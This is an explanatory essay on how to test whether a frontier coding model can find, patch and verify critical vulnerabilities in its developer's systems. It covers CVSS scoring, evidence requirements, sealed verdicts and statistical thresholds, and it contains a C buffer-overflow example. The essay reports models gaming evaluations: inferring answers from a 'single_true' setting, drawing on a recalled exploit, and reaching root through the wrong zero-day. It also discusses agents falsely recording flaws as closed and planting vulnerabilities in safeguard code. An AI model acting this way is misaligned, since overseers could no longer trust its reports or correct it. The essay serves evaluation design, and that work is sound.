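# Can a frontier coding model find, fix and verify a critical vulnerability in its own code or training infrastructure?

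## The question, its terms and the critical severity score

A frontier coding model is one of the most capable AI models of its time at writing and changing software. A coding agent is such a model with tools that let it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Coding agents also look for security flaws and write fixes for those they find. The companies that build these agents have their own software to protect, including the agent's code, the services customers use and the infrastructure that trains the next model. The question is whether a coding model can find a critical security flaw in that software without a tip from outside, write the fix without a person directing it, and confirm that the fix works without a person checking.

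The answer affects how quickly a developer can fix vulnerabilities in the systems that hold its most valuable property, and how much of that work it can safely leave unsupervised. A model that can find, fix and verify a vulnerability by itself can work overnight without waiting for an engineer to be free. But if the model wrongly reports that a vulnerability is fixed, the developer may be worse off than before, because nobody will keep looking for it.

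### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains its models on a cluster of several thousand machines. The job scheduler, the program that decides which machine runs which task, accepts commands at two addresses on the cluster's network, but its programmers forgot to require a login at one of them. Anyone who can reach that address can run any program on the training machines, copy the data or tamper with the model. A coding agent finds the missing check during a general review of the cluster software. It writes a short script that submits a job without a password, and the job runs. It then edits the scheduler to require a login at both addresses and runs the script again. This time the scheduler refuses the job, and the agent records the flaw as closed.

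The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. It is called a zero-day as long as the scheduler's maintainers do not know about it, because they have had zero days to fix it. The agent's script is a proof of concept, an input or program that shows a vulnerability is real by triggering it.

The edit to the scheduler is a patch, and here it is a root-cause fix, meaning that it removes the flaw itself rather than just blocking the one input known to trigger it. If the agent had only blocked jobs with the name its script used, the script would still have failed on its second run, but the flaw would have remained. Validation is the check that a patch closes the flaw, adds no new one and leaves intended behaviour intact. The agent's second run of the script covers a small part of that. For instance, it doesn't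 test whether the researchers' own jobs still start.

People did some of the work in the story. They wrote the harness, the program around the model that gives it targets, tools, instructions and checks, and they chose to aim it at the cluster. They could also have added a human gate, a point where a person must approve before the process continues. Many companies have one wherever a change reaches a live system.

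The question then comes down to a three-part test:

1. Detection without external reports. The agent finds the flaw with no prior pointer to it from outside, such as an advisory (a public notice about a flaw), a bug ticket or a published fix.
2. A fix without human direction. The agent writes the patch, and no person picks the approach or corrects the draft.
3. Validation without human verification. The agent and whatever automatic checks it can call on establish that the patch does its job, and no person reviews the result before it counts as done.

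The answer is a full yes only if the model finds, fixes and verifies the same flaw, and that flaw is critical and in the developer's own systems. People may build the harness, pay for the machines and order the review, but help with the particular flaw disqualifies a result. The distinction is not always clear, because people who build a harness that sends the model straight to the login code have done some of the finding.

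Small changes to the story would change the verdict. If an engineer had written in the instructions that the scheduler "might be too open", the agent would not have detected the flaw unaided, however good its patch. The same is true if the scheduler's maintainers had published a fix a month earlier and the cluster still ran the old version. Matching a version number to an advisory is useful, but somebody else would have found the flaw. If the scheduler also listens at a third address that the agent never examined, the flaw has been wrongly recorded as closed, and nobody is in a position to notice. Each part needs its own kind of proof, and mistakes are easiest to miss in validation.

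### What "its own" can mean

A coding model has no single body of code that belongs to it, so "its own code" can refer to quite different things.

The narrowest meaning of "its own code" is the source code of the agent, the program that passes the user's request to the model, reads and writes files on the user's machine, runs commands, and decides when to stop and ask for permission. When a company sells a coding agent, this code includes much of the harness. A flaw in it exposes the people who installed the agent.

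The developer's own codebase consists of the agent's source code and the developer's products and services. These products and services include the servers that answer requests, the website, the systems that hold accounts and payments, and the company's internal tools. Most of this is ordinary software like that of any large internet company, and its flaws are mostly ordinary too.

Training infrastructure consists of the machines, cluster software, package repositories and computing libraries used to train, test and serve the model. The invented scheduler is part of it. Developers write some of this software themselves and take much of the rest from open-source projects, which makes the test less clear-cut. If an agent finds a flaw in an open-source library that its developer uses for training, the flaw is in the training infrastructure, but the code is also other people's. The developer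 can patch its own copy at once, but the library's human maintainers decide whether the patch enters the shared version.

None of this applies to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine what it produces. Weights have no faulty line that an agent could find and rewrite. If a model can be tricked into following instructions hidden in a file, its developer can train it further or put filters around it. Either may make the trick work less often, but neither is a patch like the scheduler's new login check. The programs that load the weights and serve the model, however, are code and can have vulnerabilities like any other code.

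### How a flaw scores 9.0 or more

A vulnerability is "critical" if it scores from 9.0 to 10.0 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams around the world, maintains the system. Security notices usually give the base score, which reflects the characteristics of a flaw that don't change over time and assumes a reasonable worst case across all the places where people run the software.

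To produce a base score, an analyst who follows FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* chooses values for eight metrics. Four describe the attack:

- Attack vector (AV): whether the attacker can strike from across a network, only from an adjacent network, only from an account or file on the machine, or only by touching the hardware.
- Attack complexity (AC): low if the attacker can expect to succeed every time, high if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control.
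- Privileges required (PR): none, those of an ordinary user, or those of an administrator.
- User interaction (UI): whether some other person has to do something, such as open a file.

Three more describe the damage: whether the attacker can read data (confidentiality, C), change it (integrity, I) or stop the system from working (availability, A). The remaining metric is scope, which changes when the damage crosses a security boundary, as when a program breaks out of a sandbox and reaches the machine underneath.

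Every value stands for a constant. Where scope is unchanged, the formula runs:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to the next tenth

If the impact is zero, so is the score. High damage counts as 0.56, low damage as 0.22 and none as 0. When all three kinds of damage are high, the bracket equals 1 − 0.44³, or about 0.915, and the impact is 5.87. This formula allows no higher impact, so the rest of the score depends on how the attacker gets in.

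| Case, with full impact | AV × AC × PR × UI | Exploitability | Sum | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack over the network, no login | 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 | 3.89 | 9.76 | 9.8 (critical) |
| Attack over the network, ordinary login | 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 | 2.84 | 8.71 | 8.8 (high) |
| Ordinary local user gains root, meaning full control of the machine | 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 | 1.83 | 7.71 | 7.8 (high) |

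The scheduler is the case in the top row. If its programmers had required an ordinary staff login but made another mistake that gave every staff member full control of the cluster, the flaw would have scored 8.8 and would not have counted as critical.

With scope unchanged, a vulnerability can reach the critical threshold of 9.0 only if an attacker can exploit it over the network, with low complexity, without a login and without any action by a user. If any of these four conditions fails, the score is at most 8.8. Even when all four hold, at least two of the three kinds of damage must be high. The requirements are looser when scope changes, because version 3.1 then uses a different impact equation and multiplies the total by 1.08. For example, a flaw that lets an ordinary cluster user's job break out of its sandbox and take over the host can score 9.9, even though the attacker needs a login.

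Many famous flaws score well below the critical threshold. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, let anyone on the internet read fragments of a server's memory, including passwords and keys. Cobb (2015) recounts on an IBM blog that its base score was 5.0 under version 2, which did not reflect the outrage, and rose to 7.5 under version 3. It scored no higher because an attacker could read data but could not alter or halt anything. The impact is therefore 6.42 × 0.56, or 3.60, and adding an exploitability of 3.89 gives 7.48. POODLE, a widely reported 2014 attack on an old encryption protocol, fell from 4.3 to 3.1 between the two versions, and a buffer overflow in Adobe Acrobat fell from 9.3 to 7.8.

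The Acrobat score is relevant to coding agents. FIRST classes an attack that relies on a user opening a malicious document as local and requiring user interaction, which gives a score of 7.8 if the impact is full. A scorer who treats opening a malicious code repository the same way will give 7.8 to a flaw that lets an attacker take full control of a programmer's laptop.

### Versions and scorers disagree

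CVSS had no "critical" rating until version 3. Under version 2, "high" covered every score from 7.0 to 10.0, according to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Dark Reading's *CVSS 4.0 Offers Significantly More Patching Context* cites a Cisco study of 3,862 vulnerabilities, whose average base score rose from 6.5 under version 2 to 7.4 under version 3.

In version 4.0, released in November 2023, FIRST replaced the formula above with scores based on expert rankings, a procedure described in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023). The working group sorted about 15 million possible combinations of metrics into 270 groups and asked experts to compare the groups. It turned the comparisons into a ranking with Elo, the algorithm that ranks chess players from their results. Five of the working group's more than thirty members then marked where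 in the ranking they thought critical should begin, and FIRST took the average.

Attack complexity shows how much this can matter. If the network attack with no login and full impact is hard to carry out, the complexity constant in version 3.1 falls from 0.77 to 0.44, exploitability falls to 2.22, and the score is 8.1. Vulners, a database of vulnerability records, lists this combination and score for CVE-2024-30020, a Microsoft flaw (a CVE number identifies a flaw's entry in the public catalogue). Version 3.1 applies the same penalty whether an attacker must win a race condition, which can be retried until the timing works, or defeat a memory protection, which takes real engineering. FIRST had become unhappy with this single penalty, and its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) splits the metric in two. Attack complexity now covers defences that the attacker must get around,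 and a new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that must hold for the attack to work.

The split also changed the scores. In FIRST's version 4.0 calculator, a network attack that needs no login and has full impact on the vulnerable system scores 9.3 if it is easy and 9.2 if the attacker must defeat a defence. That difficulty used to lower the score by 1.7 points and now lowers it by 0.1, so the same flaw moves from high to critical. The score for the easy attack has fallen slightly. *v3.1 vs v4.0*, an unofficial guide for practitioners, gives the example of a flaw in the Confluence wiki software that drops from 9.8 to 9.3. A claim that a model found a critical flaw is therefore incomplete unless it gives the version used to score it.

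A severity score is also incomplete without the name of whoever assigned it. NVD compares its metric choices with those of other organisations that score flaws. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 08/22/2025* (2025) gives the vulnerability database VulDB an agreement figure of 60.9 out of 100. For one flaw in the sample, they agree on only five of the eight metrics. VulDB rated the damage to confidentiality and integrity low, while NVD's analysts rated it high because the description listed no limiting factors. Such disagreements can determine whether a flaw is rated critical. A network flaw that needs no login can score 7.3 if the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability is rated low, and 9.8 if all three are rated high. Scorers can also agree almost completely. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 01/21/2026* (2026) gives the security company VulnCheck a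 figure of 98.1.

The organisation that maintains the software usually sets the base score, or someone does so on its behalf. A model developer would therefore usually score flaws in its own systems, and outsiders may never see the scores for internal ones. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to include the vector string, a line of abbreviations that records the value of each metric. Readers can use the string to recalculate the score and dispute the values chosen, which they can't do if they are told only that a flaw is "critical".

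Even careful scorers could disagree about the scheduler. Its cluster is probably not open to the internet, but FIRST instructs scorers under version 3.1 to choose "network" even if the attacker must already be inside the corporate network, so the base score stays at 9.8. A company may, however, adjust the score to its own circumstances. The version 4.0 specification gives the example of systems on an isolated network, for which "network" may be lowered to "adjacent". Under version 3.1, that change alone lowers the scheduler's score from 9.8 to 8.8. If the missing login was a setting rather than a programmer's oversight, and the scheduler's manual warned never to run it that way, the maintainers could also reply that their software has no vulnerability at all, because FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 calls a configuration unreasonable if it conflicts with the documented guidance.

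The 9.0 threshold is therefore usable but imprecise. When FIRST fitted the version 3.1 formula to its experts' judgments, it accepted a tolerance of half a point, so a combination the experts rated high may score up to 9.3. A result at 8.8 therefore deserves nearly as much weight as one at 9.1.

### Severity and difficulty

A CVSS score measures how severe a flaw is and doesn't account for the effort of finding it. FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker has already located the vulnerability and to disregard how anyone found it. Even the attack complexity metric covers only the difficulty of exploiting a known flaw.

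The effort needed to fix a vulnerability does not affect the score either. Version 3.1 has an optional remediation metric, but it records only whether a fix exists. An official patch multiplies the score by 0.95, which lowers a 9.8 to a 9.4, however long the patch took to write. Version 4.0 drops that metric and adds one for "vulnerability response effort", which describes how hard it is for customers to apply a response and does not change the score.

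A severe flaw can therefore be easy to find and fix. Anybody who thought of sending the scheduler a job without a password would find its flaw within minutes, and the patch is a few lines long. By contrast, an expert might need weeks to find a flaw deep in an operating system that lets an ordinary local user gain root through a precise sequence of memory operations, and longer to repair it without breaking something else. With scope unchanged, that flaw cannot score above 7.8. A model that handled only the operating system flaw would have shown far more skill than one that handled the scheduler, but would not have met the 9.0 threshold. The threshold selects the flaws where a false "closed" does the most harm, so a model's capability has to be judged from the flaw itself rather than from its score.

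## What evidence each part of the test requires

An outsider can accept that a model found, fixed and verified a flaw by itself only if someone kept records while it worked. The records must show what the model read, what people told it and when it declared the flaw fixed. Developers can rarely reconstruct these records afterwards, because by then their engineers know where the flaw was and what a good patch looks like.

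The amount of evidence required depends on the claim. One fully documented case in a developer's own systems would show that a model can find, fix and verify a critical vulnerability there. A developer that wants to let the model do this unsupervised also needs to know how often it succeeds, and how often it records a flaw as fixed when it is not.

### Detection: what the agent could have known

The observer has to rule out that the agent learned of the flaw from an outside source, including advisories, bug tickets, published fixes and crash reports. Other sources are easier to overlook, such as a code comment that reads "add login check later" or a version history that continues past the date of the fix.

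The developer can remove any material that mentions the flaw from the agent's reach, or leave it there and log every file the agent opens, every command it runs and every page it loads. Removal is more convincing because an observer relying on the log has to check that the agent read nothing about the flaw before finding it, and the log of a long run may have many thousands of entries.

Some tests give the model the flaw, so even a perfect score on them is not evidence that it can find one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's flagship model, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into an attack, so the model receives a short description of each flaw, the patch, and the version history up to the fix.

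A log also can't show what a model remembers from its training. In one ExploitBench task, Astra received the description and patch of CVE-2023-6702 but failed to build a working exploit from them. It then recalled a different published flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and used it to run code of its choice. OpenAI believes that such contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, may have inflated the score. It therefore built a second set of 20 V8 flaws (*Path to Astra*, 2026) that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. Another safeguard is to test on unpublished code, as SRE-Bench does with 19 privately developed programs. It tests whether models can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source.

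An unpublished flaw in a developer's own code could still be in the model's training data, because the company may have trained the model on its internal code and bug tickets. The company would have to show that a programmer introduced the flaw after the training cutoff, or search the training data and find no mention of it. The model may use general knowledge, so if it has learned from thousands of published flaws that programmers forget login checks, and then notices a missing one in new code, it still counts as having found the flaw itself.

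Other people may also find the same flaw at about the same time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents turned 948 distinct flaws in the Linux kernel into exploits that give an ordinary user root. When the scan and manual analysis ended after ten days, kernel developers had already patched 61 of the flaws, and people were discussing 299 in public. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* says 588 of the 948 were previously unknown, so somebody else already knew about the other 360. The agents may have found those 360 unaided, but proving it would require a dated log.

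The observer also needs the full prompt and a record of who wrote it, who chose the target and what those people knew. An instruction like "Review the scheduler" is a hint if the person who wrote it already knew of the flaw. In the Linux run, OpenAI's team chose the kernel, which has more than 40 million lines of code, so the choice didn't point to any particular flaw. A first group of agents, not the team, then narrowed the search to about 7% of that code, the security-relevant parts that low-privileged users can reach.

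### The fix: what people told the agent

For the fix, nobody may tell the agent what causes the flaw, where it is or how to repair it, and nobody may choose among the agent's patches. OpenAI used a similar rule when its experts tested whether Astra could find and exploit flaws in a browser and an operating system. The experts supervised only for safety and validation, and were not allowed to supply knowledge or ideas or to influence the direction of the research. According to the OpenAI card, in most research of this kind a person directs the agent, contributes ideas, points it to parts of the software that the person knows and keeps it out of dead ends. A patching trial could adopt OpenAI's rule almost unchanged.

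The browser test also shows how easily people can end up giving an agent some direction. Astra had a working exploit after 29 hours, but the experts then determined that the build it had attacked lacked some of the released product's security protections. They asked it to adapt the exploit to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The experts had noticed the problem and set the next task, although they had not told Astra how to do it. If a person told a patching agent that its patch worked only on the test build, the agent's second patch would no longer count as a fix made without human direction.

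If engineers run an agent twenty times and submit the best patch, the patch alone doesn't show that people chose it. The observer therefore needs to know the number of runs and see every candidate patch. A program may choose the patch instead if its rule was fixed in advance, for instance to take the first patch that passes all existing tests.

Feedback from compilers and existing tests is also allowed, since it was available before anyone knew of the flaw. A new test that an engineer writes to trigger this particular flaw is a hint, and so are changes to the harness. If people adjust the instructions after seeing the results, the next run belongs to a new trial.

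### Validation: the verdict comes before the review

For validation, the agent has to record a verdict of "closed", "still open" or "unsure" for each flaw, along with the checks it ran, before any person looks at the patch. A "closed" verdict has to cover everything in the definition of validation.

The developer can prove the order of events with a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the files it was computed from. When the agent finishes, a program hashes the verdict and the patch and sends the hash to an outsider. When the developer later releases the files, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that these are the files the agent produced. The outsider must receive the hashes for all runs, because otherwise the developer could hash a hundred verdicts and release only the good ones.

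Experts can grade an agent's sealed verdict without compromising the evidence, because their judgement can no longer affect what the agent decided. Approval before release does affect the result, because the reviewer removes bad patches. Suppose an agent declares 100 flaws closed, but 20 of the patches are wrong. A reviewer approves the 80 good patches and catches 18 of the bad ones. The company then releases 82 patches, two of which are wrong, and can truthfully report a failure rate of 2.4%, even though the agent's own failure rate was 20%.

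Help Net Security reports that in OpenAI's Linux work, security researchers review every exploit, patch and proposed severity rating before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a similar arrangement for other open-source software. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reproduce each finding, reassess its severity and prepare patches, and the maintainers decide what to deploy. These precautions are sensible, given how many false alarms the models produce, and a developer could keep them and still measure the agent. It could seal the agent's verdict before the reviewers open the patch, then publish how often they disagreed with it.

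OpenAI has published one figure of this kind, though for exploits. In an early Linux run, the agents claimed 200 successful root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had reached root through a different zero-day from the one assigned. OpenAI then tightened the rules and added an independent check that each exploit uses the intended bug. Mistaking one flaw for another would be worse in patching. If the agent's test script triggers some other flaw, it may keep working after a good patch or stop working after a useless one, so the result doesn't show whether the patch fixed the intended flaw.

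*A thousand fewer paths to root*, OpenAI's account of the Linux run, says that the company's pipeline "validated and generated patches for" the 948 vulnerabilities. Validation here is the stage in which agents try to trigger each suspected flaw to confirm that it is real. It comes before patch generation, so it does not check the patches.

### Planted flaws and natural flaws

A tester can plant flaws in a copy of the software or let the agent search for existing ones. A tester who plants flaws knows where they all are and can count the ones the agent misses. The tester can also choose their severity and plant enough of them for the statistical analysis.

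Planted flaws may not resemble real ones. A login check missing from otherwise careful code may stand out, while many real flaws develop through years of small changes by different people. Details of the test setup can also reveal the answer. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models had to identify which of five candidate proteins bound to a target, without being told how many did. Some interim versions of Astra worked out the number from a setting whose name included "single_true". Similarly, the date of a file, the style of a comment or an odd entry in the version history can reveal a planted flaw.

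Natural flaws are realistic by definition, but severe ones are rare, and nobody knows how many the agent has missed. OpenAI's agents listed 2,308 possible bugs in the Linux kernel and triggered 1,724 of them, or 74.7%. That figure measures how many of the agents' leads could be reproduced, not how many flaws they overlooked. Testers can measure misses only when they have a list of the flaws to be found. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports one such test, in which GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model, found 40.3% of the vulnerabilities without access to the source code, and so missed about three in five.

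A separate search by a human team gives a rough estimate of how many natural flaws the agent missed. Suppose the agent finds 40 flaws and the team finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The agent has then found two-thirds of the team's flaws. If it also found two-thirds of all flaws, there are 60 in total, including ten that neither side found. This estimate is probably too low, because both sides tend to find the easy flaws, which makes their lists overlap more than those of two unrelated searches would.

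Previously fixed flaws are a compromise between planted and natural ones. A developer can restore its code to the state it was in before engineers fixed a flaw. OpenAI does something similar with ordinary bugs. Its internal debugging test consists of 41 bugs from its own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve, and Astra scored 78.05%. These bugs are real and have known answers, but the original ticket and fix may be in the training data, and the collection can include only bugs that people found.

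### Severity: scores from people who haven't seen the agent's

An agent that scores its own finding could raise the flaw's severity rating from high to critical by changing a single value. The developer may also want a high score for an announcement about its model, or a low one because the flaw was in its own product.

At least two people from outside the company should score each flaw. They need the code, the proof of concept and a description of how the developer runs the software, but not the agent's score. Each writes down a CVSS vector string and the version of CVSS used, and they resolve any disagreements before anyone sees the agent's score. They can score planted flaws before the trial starts. If they receive planted and natural flaws mixed together without labels, they can't score either kind more generously.

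Some of OpenAI's reported findings have an outside rating. NDTV reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and that Mozilla, which makes the browser, classified them as high severity. The same article mentions 304 "critical" Linux findings but gives no CVSS score for them. The 948 root exploits start from an ordinary user's account. Under CVSS version 3.1, such an attack scores 7.8, or at most 8.8 if scope changes, and a critical rating requires at least 9.0. So either the 304 include flaws that an attacker can reach in some other way, or "critical" comes from a different scale.

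A detailed description of a flaw can be more useful than a severity label because readers can use it to estimate the score themselves. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra could exploit a flaw in a widely used cloud database to read and modify arbitrary data without a login. The Astra card gives no score for the flaw. Under CVSS version 3.1, its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44²), or 5.18, even if the attacker can't halt the database. If the attack works over the network, is easy and needs no help from another user, exploitability adds 3.89. The total rounds up to 9.1, which is critical.

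### How many successes are enough

Suppose an agent finds 90% of the flaws in a test, writes a correct patch for 80% of those it finds, and rightly confirms 70% of the correct patches. It completes all three steps for 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 of the flaws, or about half. To do so for 90% of the flaws, it would need a success rate of about 96.5% at every step.

Multiplying the rates is valid only if the tester measures each one on the flaws for which the agent succeeded at the previous step. If three separate tests on the same mix of flaws gave 90%, 80% and 70%, the share that succeeds at all three steps could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. It would be 70% if the agent's failures overlapped as much as possible, and 40% if it never failed twice on the same flaw.

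The chain also leaves out the more dangerous error, which is accepting a wrong patch. In the example, the agent wrote wrong patches for 180 of the 900 flaws it found. If it accepts a fifth of them, 36 of the 540 flaws it records as closed (6.7%) are still open. An agent that approved every patch would do better on the chain, finishing with 72%, because it would confirm all 720 correct patches. But one in five of the flaws it recorded as closed would still be open. If a trial measures only how often the agent confirms correct patches, an agent can get a perfect score without checking any of them.

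How many "closed" verdicts must graders confirm before a developer can claim that fewer than 5% are false? If the true failure rate were 5%, the probability of *n* correct verdicts in a row would be 0.95 to the power of *n*. For 58 verdicts that is 5.1%, and for 59 it is 4.8%. A run of 59 without a failure therefore supports the claim with 95% confidence. Shorter runs support much weaker claims:

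| Correct verdicts in a row | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One failure raises the required number of verdicts from 59 to 93, and two raise it to 124. Even a model with a true failure rate of 1% would get through 59 verdicts without a failure only 55% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent, but repeated attempts at the same flaws are not independent evidence about other flaws. Anthropic had its Claude model Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. It succeeded twice, while a later model, Mythos Preview, succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. These results are good evidence that the two models differ on those flaws, but they wouldn't justify a failure rate for databases or job schedulers,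 and neither would 59 patches for one missing login check.

The table also shows that one success, if its records are complete, establishes only that the task is possible. It provides almost no evidence of how reliably a model can do the task, and even less if the developer doesn't disclose how many attempts it made.

### A complete trial

To meet all these conditions, the developer could copy its coding agent's source, one of its services, its cluster software and its package repositories to machines with no connection to the internet or the live systems. The copy would contain invented customer data and passwords that don't work on any real system. Irregular reported working without public internet access when it tested Astra, whereas OpenAI's own experts gave the model web access. If the agent needed documentation, the testers would provide a saved collection that they had checked for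 security advisories.

An outside team then plants flaws that the scorers rate as critical. The agent in the example above recorded 54% of flaws as closed, so the team would need to plant about 110 to expect 59 "closed" verdicts. That many flaws in one system would be unrealistic and would alert the agent to the test. The team could instead make 22 copies of the system and plant five flaws in each, written in the style of the surrounding code and with a matching version history. The natural flaws are the same in every copy, so each counts only once.

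The agent gets only one prompt, written by someone who doesn't know where the planted flaws are. The instructions are to review the systems for security flaws, repair any it finds and record which flaws are closed. The agent has a fixed amount of time and computing power, and nobody changes the harness until the last copy is done. People may stop a run for safety reasons, but they must still include it in the count.

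When a run ends, a program seals the patches and verdicts. The natural flaws in the results also exist in the live systems, so the developer's engineers should see those findings immediately and repair them however they like. This doesn't affect the trial, because the graders work on the sealed copy.

The graders attack each patched flaw with several triggers the agent never saw. They run a hidden set of tests for normal behaviour and read every patch for new flaws. They don't know which flaws the agent called closed. Meanwhile, a human team searches an untouched copy so the testers can estimate how many natural flaws the agent missed.

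If the agent's own patches contain too few mistakes to show how it handles them, the outside team needs to run one more test. The team writes some wrong patches, mixes them with correct ones and asks the agent to judge them all. This measures how often the agent accepts other people's mistakes, but the agent may be worse at catching its own, since it can overlook the same problem when writing a patch and when checking it.

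The trial could show that the answer is yes with a single natural flaw, if the agent found and repaired it, the outside scorers rated it 9.0 or above, and no grader could reopen it. If the agent found no critical natural flaw, the question would remain open, because the systems might not have one. The planted flaws would then show what the agent can do under test conditions and how far a developer can trust a report that a flaw is closed.

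### OpenAI's Critical threshold covers attack

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide which model capabilities need special safeguards, sets a formal threshold for work without human intervention. This threshold is the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in a model, which is unrelated to the CVSS score of a flaw. A model reaches it if it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

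On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September it designated Astra as its first model at this level, and it later gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating. Astra's rating is relevant to the first part of the three-part test. In the experts' tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system without hints about where to look. The targets were other people's software, and most of the evidence is OpenAI's own. Irregular's outside tests support this evidence but also show a limit. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges with real software and hardware, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

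The framework sets no comparable threshold for repair. Its description of the cybersecurity category mentions both defence and offence, but the High and Critical levels are defined entirely by attacks. This follows from its purpose of preventing severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that repairs software well is not an obvious route to either. The closest entry is a research category called "Undermining Safeguards", which includes the risk that a model plants vulnerabilities in the code of its own safeguards. An agent allowed to change its developer's systems without review could do this.

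OpenAI may change these definitions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Under the 2025 version, a model can be rated Critical without anyone grading its patches. OpenAI asked Astra for patches only after the experts' tests were over, and didn't report in its account of those tests whether the patches worked.

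Exploits are also much easier to grade than patches. An exploit that opens a root shell proves that the flaw exists, and anyone can rerun it. A patch works only if no input can still trigger the flaw, and no single run can prove that.

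## How far a model can validate its own patch: limits in theory

A coding agent can rerun its proof of concept, run the project's tests and reread its patch. All of these checks can pass while the vulnerability remains, because they cover only the inputs and paths that somebody thought of.

### A patch that passes its tests and leaves the flaw open

Suppose the invented scheduler keeps each job's name in a field of 64 bytes. Users can set the name when they submit a job and change it later. Both requests use the same short function, here in the C programming language:

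```c
void set_name(struct job *j, const char *src, size_t len) {
    memcpy(j->name, src, len);        /* name holds 64 bytes */
}

void submit_job(struct job *j, struct msg *m) {
    if (m->len > 64) return;          /* the patch */
    set_name(j, m->data, m->len);
}

void rename_job(struct job *j, struct msg *m) {
    set_name(j, m->data, m->len);     /* still unchecked */
}
```

The `memcpy` command copies as many bytes as the request contains. If a name is longer than 64 bytes, the excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker who chooses those bytes carefully may be able to run code on the scheduler. The agent finds the bug by submitting a job with a 5,000-byte name, which crashes the program. It then adds the line marked "the patch".

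The proof of concept now fails and the existing tests pass. The agent writes a new test that submits jobs with names of 64 and 65 bytes, and that passes too. But a rename request with a 5,000-byte name still crashes the scheduler. The patch protects one caller and leaves the faulty function as it was. A root-cause fix puts the check where the copying happens:

```c
int set_name(struct job *j, const char *src, size_t len) {
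    if (len > sizeof j->name) return -1;
    memcpy(j->name, src, len);
    return 0;
}
```

Every caller now goes through the check, including any that programmers add later. Both callers also have to handle the new return value, or users will not learn that a rename failed.

More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the bad patch, since they would all have submitted jobs. The agent could not have tried every input either, because there are 2^512 possible names of exactly 64 bytes, or about 10^154. It is more useful here to argue from the code that only the length matters, that the repaired function refuses every length above 64, and that no other code writes to the field. Such arguments often fail on the last point. A text search finds every direct call to `set_name` in seconds, but it can miss calls that large programs make through addresses stored in memory.

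### What Rice's theorem rules out

No checking program could produce that argument for every patch. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial semantic property of programs. A property is semantic if it concerns what a program does when it runs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Whether a program ever writes past the end of a field depends on its behaviour, unlike whether its text contains the word "memcpy", which a search can answer. Rice's theorem strictly concerns the results a program computes, but the reasoning behind it extends to memory errors.

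No checker can tell, for every program, whether it ever writes past the end of a field. For any program P and any input, we can build a new program that runs P on that input inside a simulator, where P's own writes can do no damage, and then deliberately writes past the end of a field. The new program commits this error exactly when P finishes, so a checker that worked for every program would reveal whether P finishes on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input.

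Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could go through every state a program can reach. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, so checking them all is impractical.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that always answers and is right about every program. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that one particular function is safe. A checker that may answer "unsure" can still be right whenever it gives a definite answer, which is a good reason to let an agent answer that way. The compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors, similarly rejects some harmless programs because it cannot prove them safe. The limit applies to any fixed procedure, whoever carries it out, so it is no reason to prefer a human reviewer to a model.

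### What a proof establishes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program should do. In Lean, a programming language and proof-writing tool, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. This is useful for self-validation because the kernel rejects a proof with a gap, regardless of who wrote it or how confident the model is in its patch.

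Models can already write such proofs for real software. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean. The converted code passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. De Moura, who is Lean's chief architect, was surprised that this was already possible.

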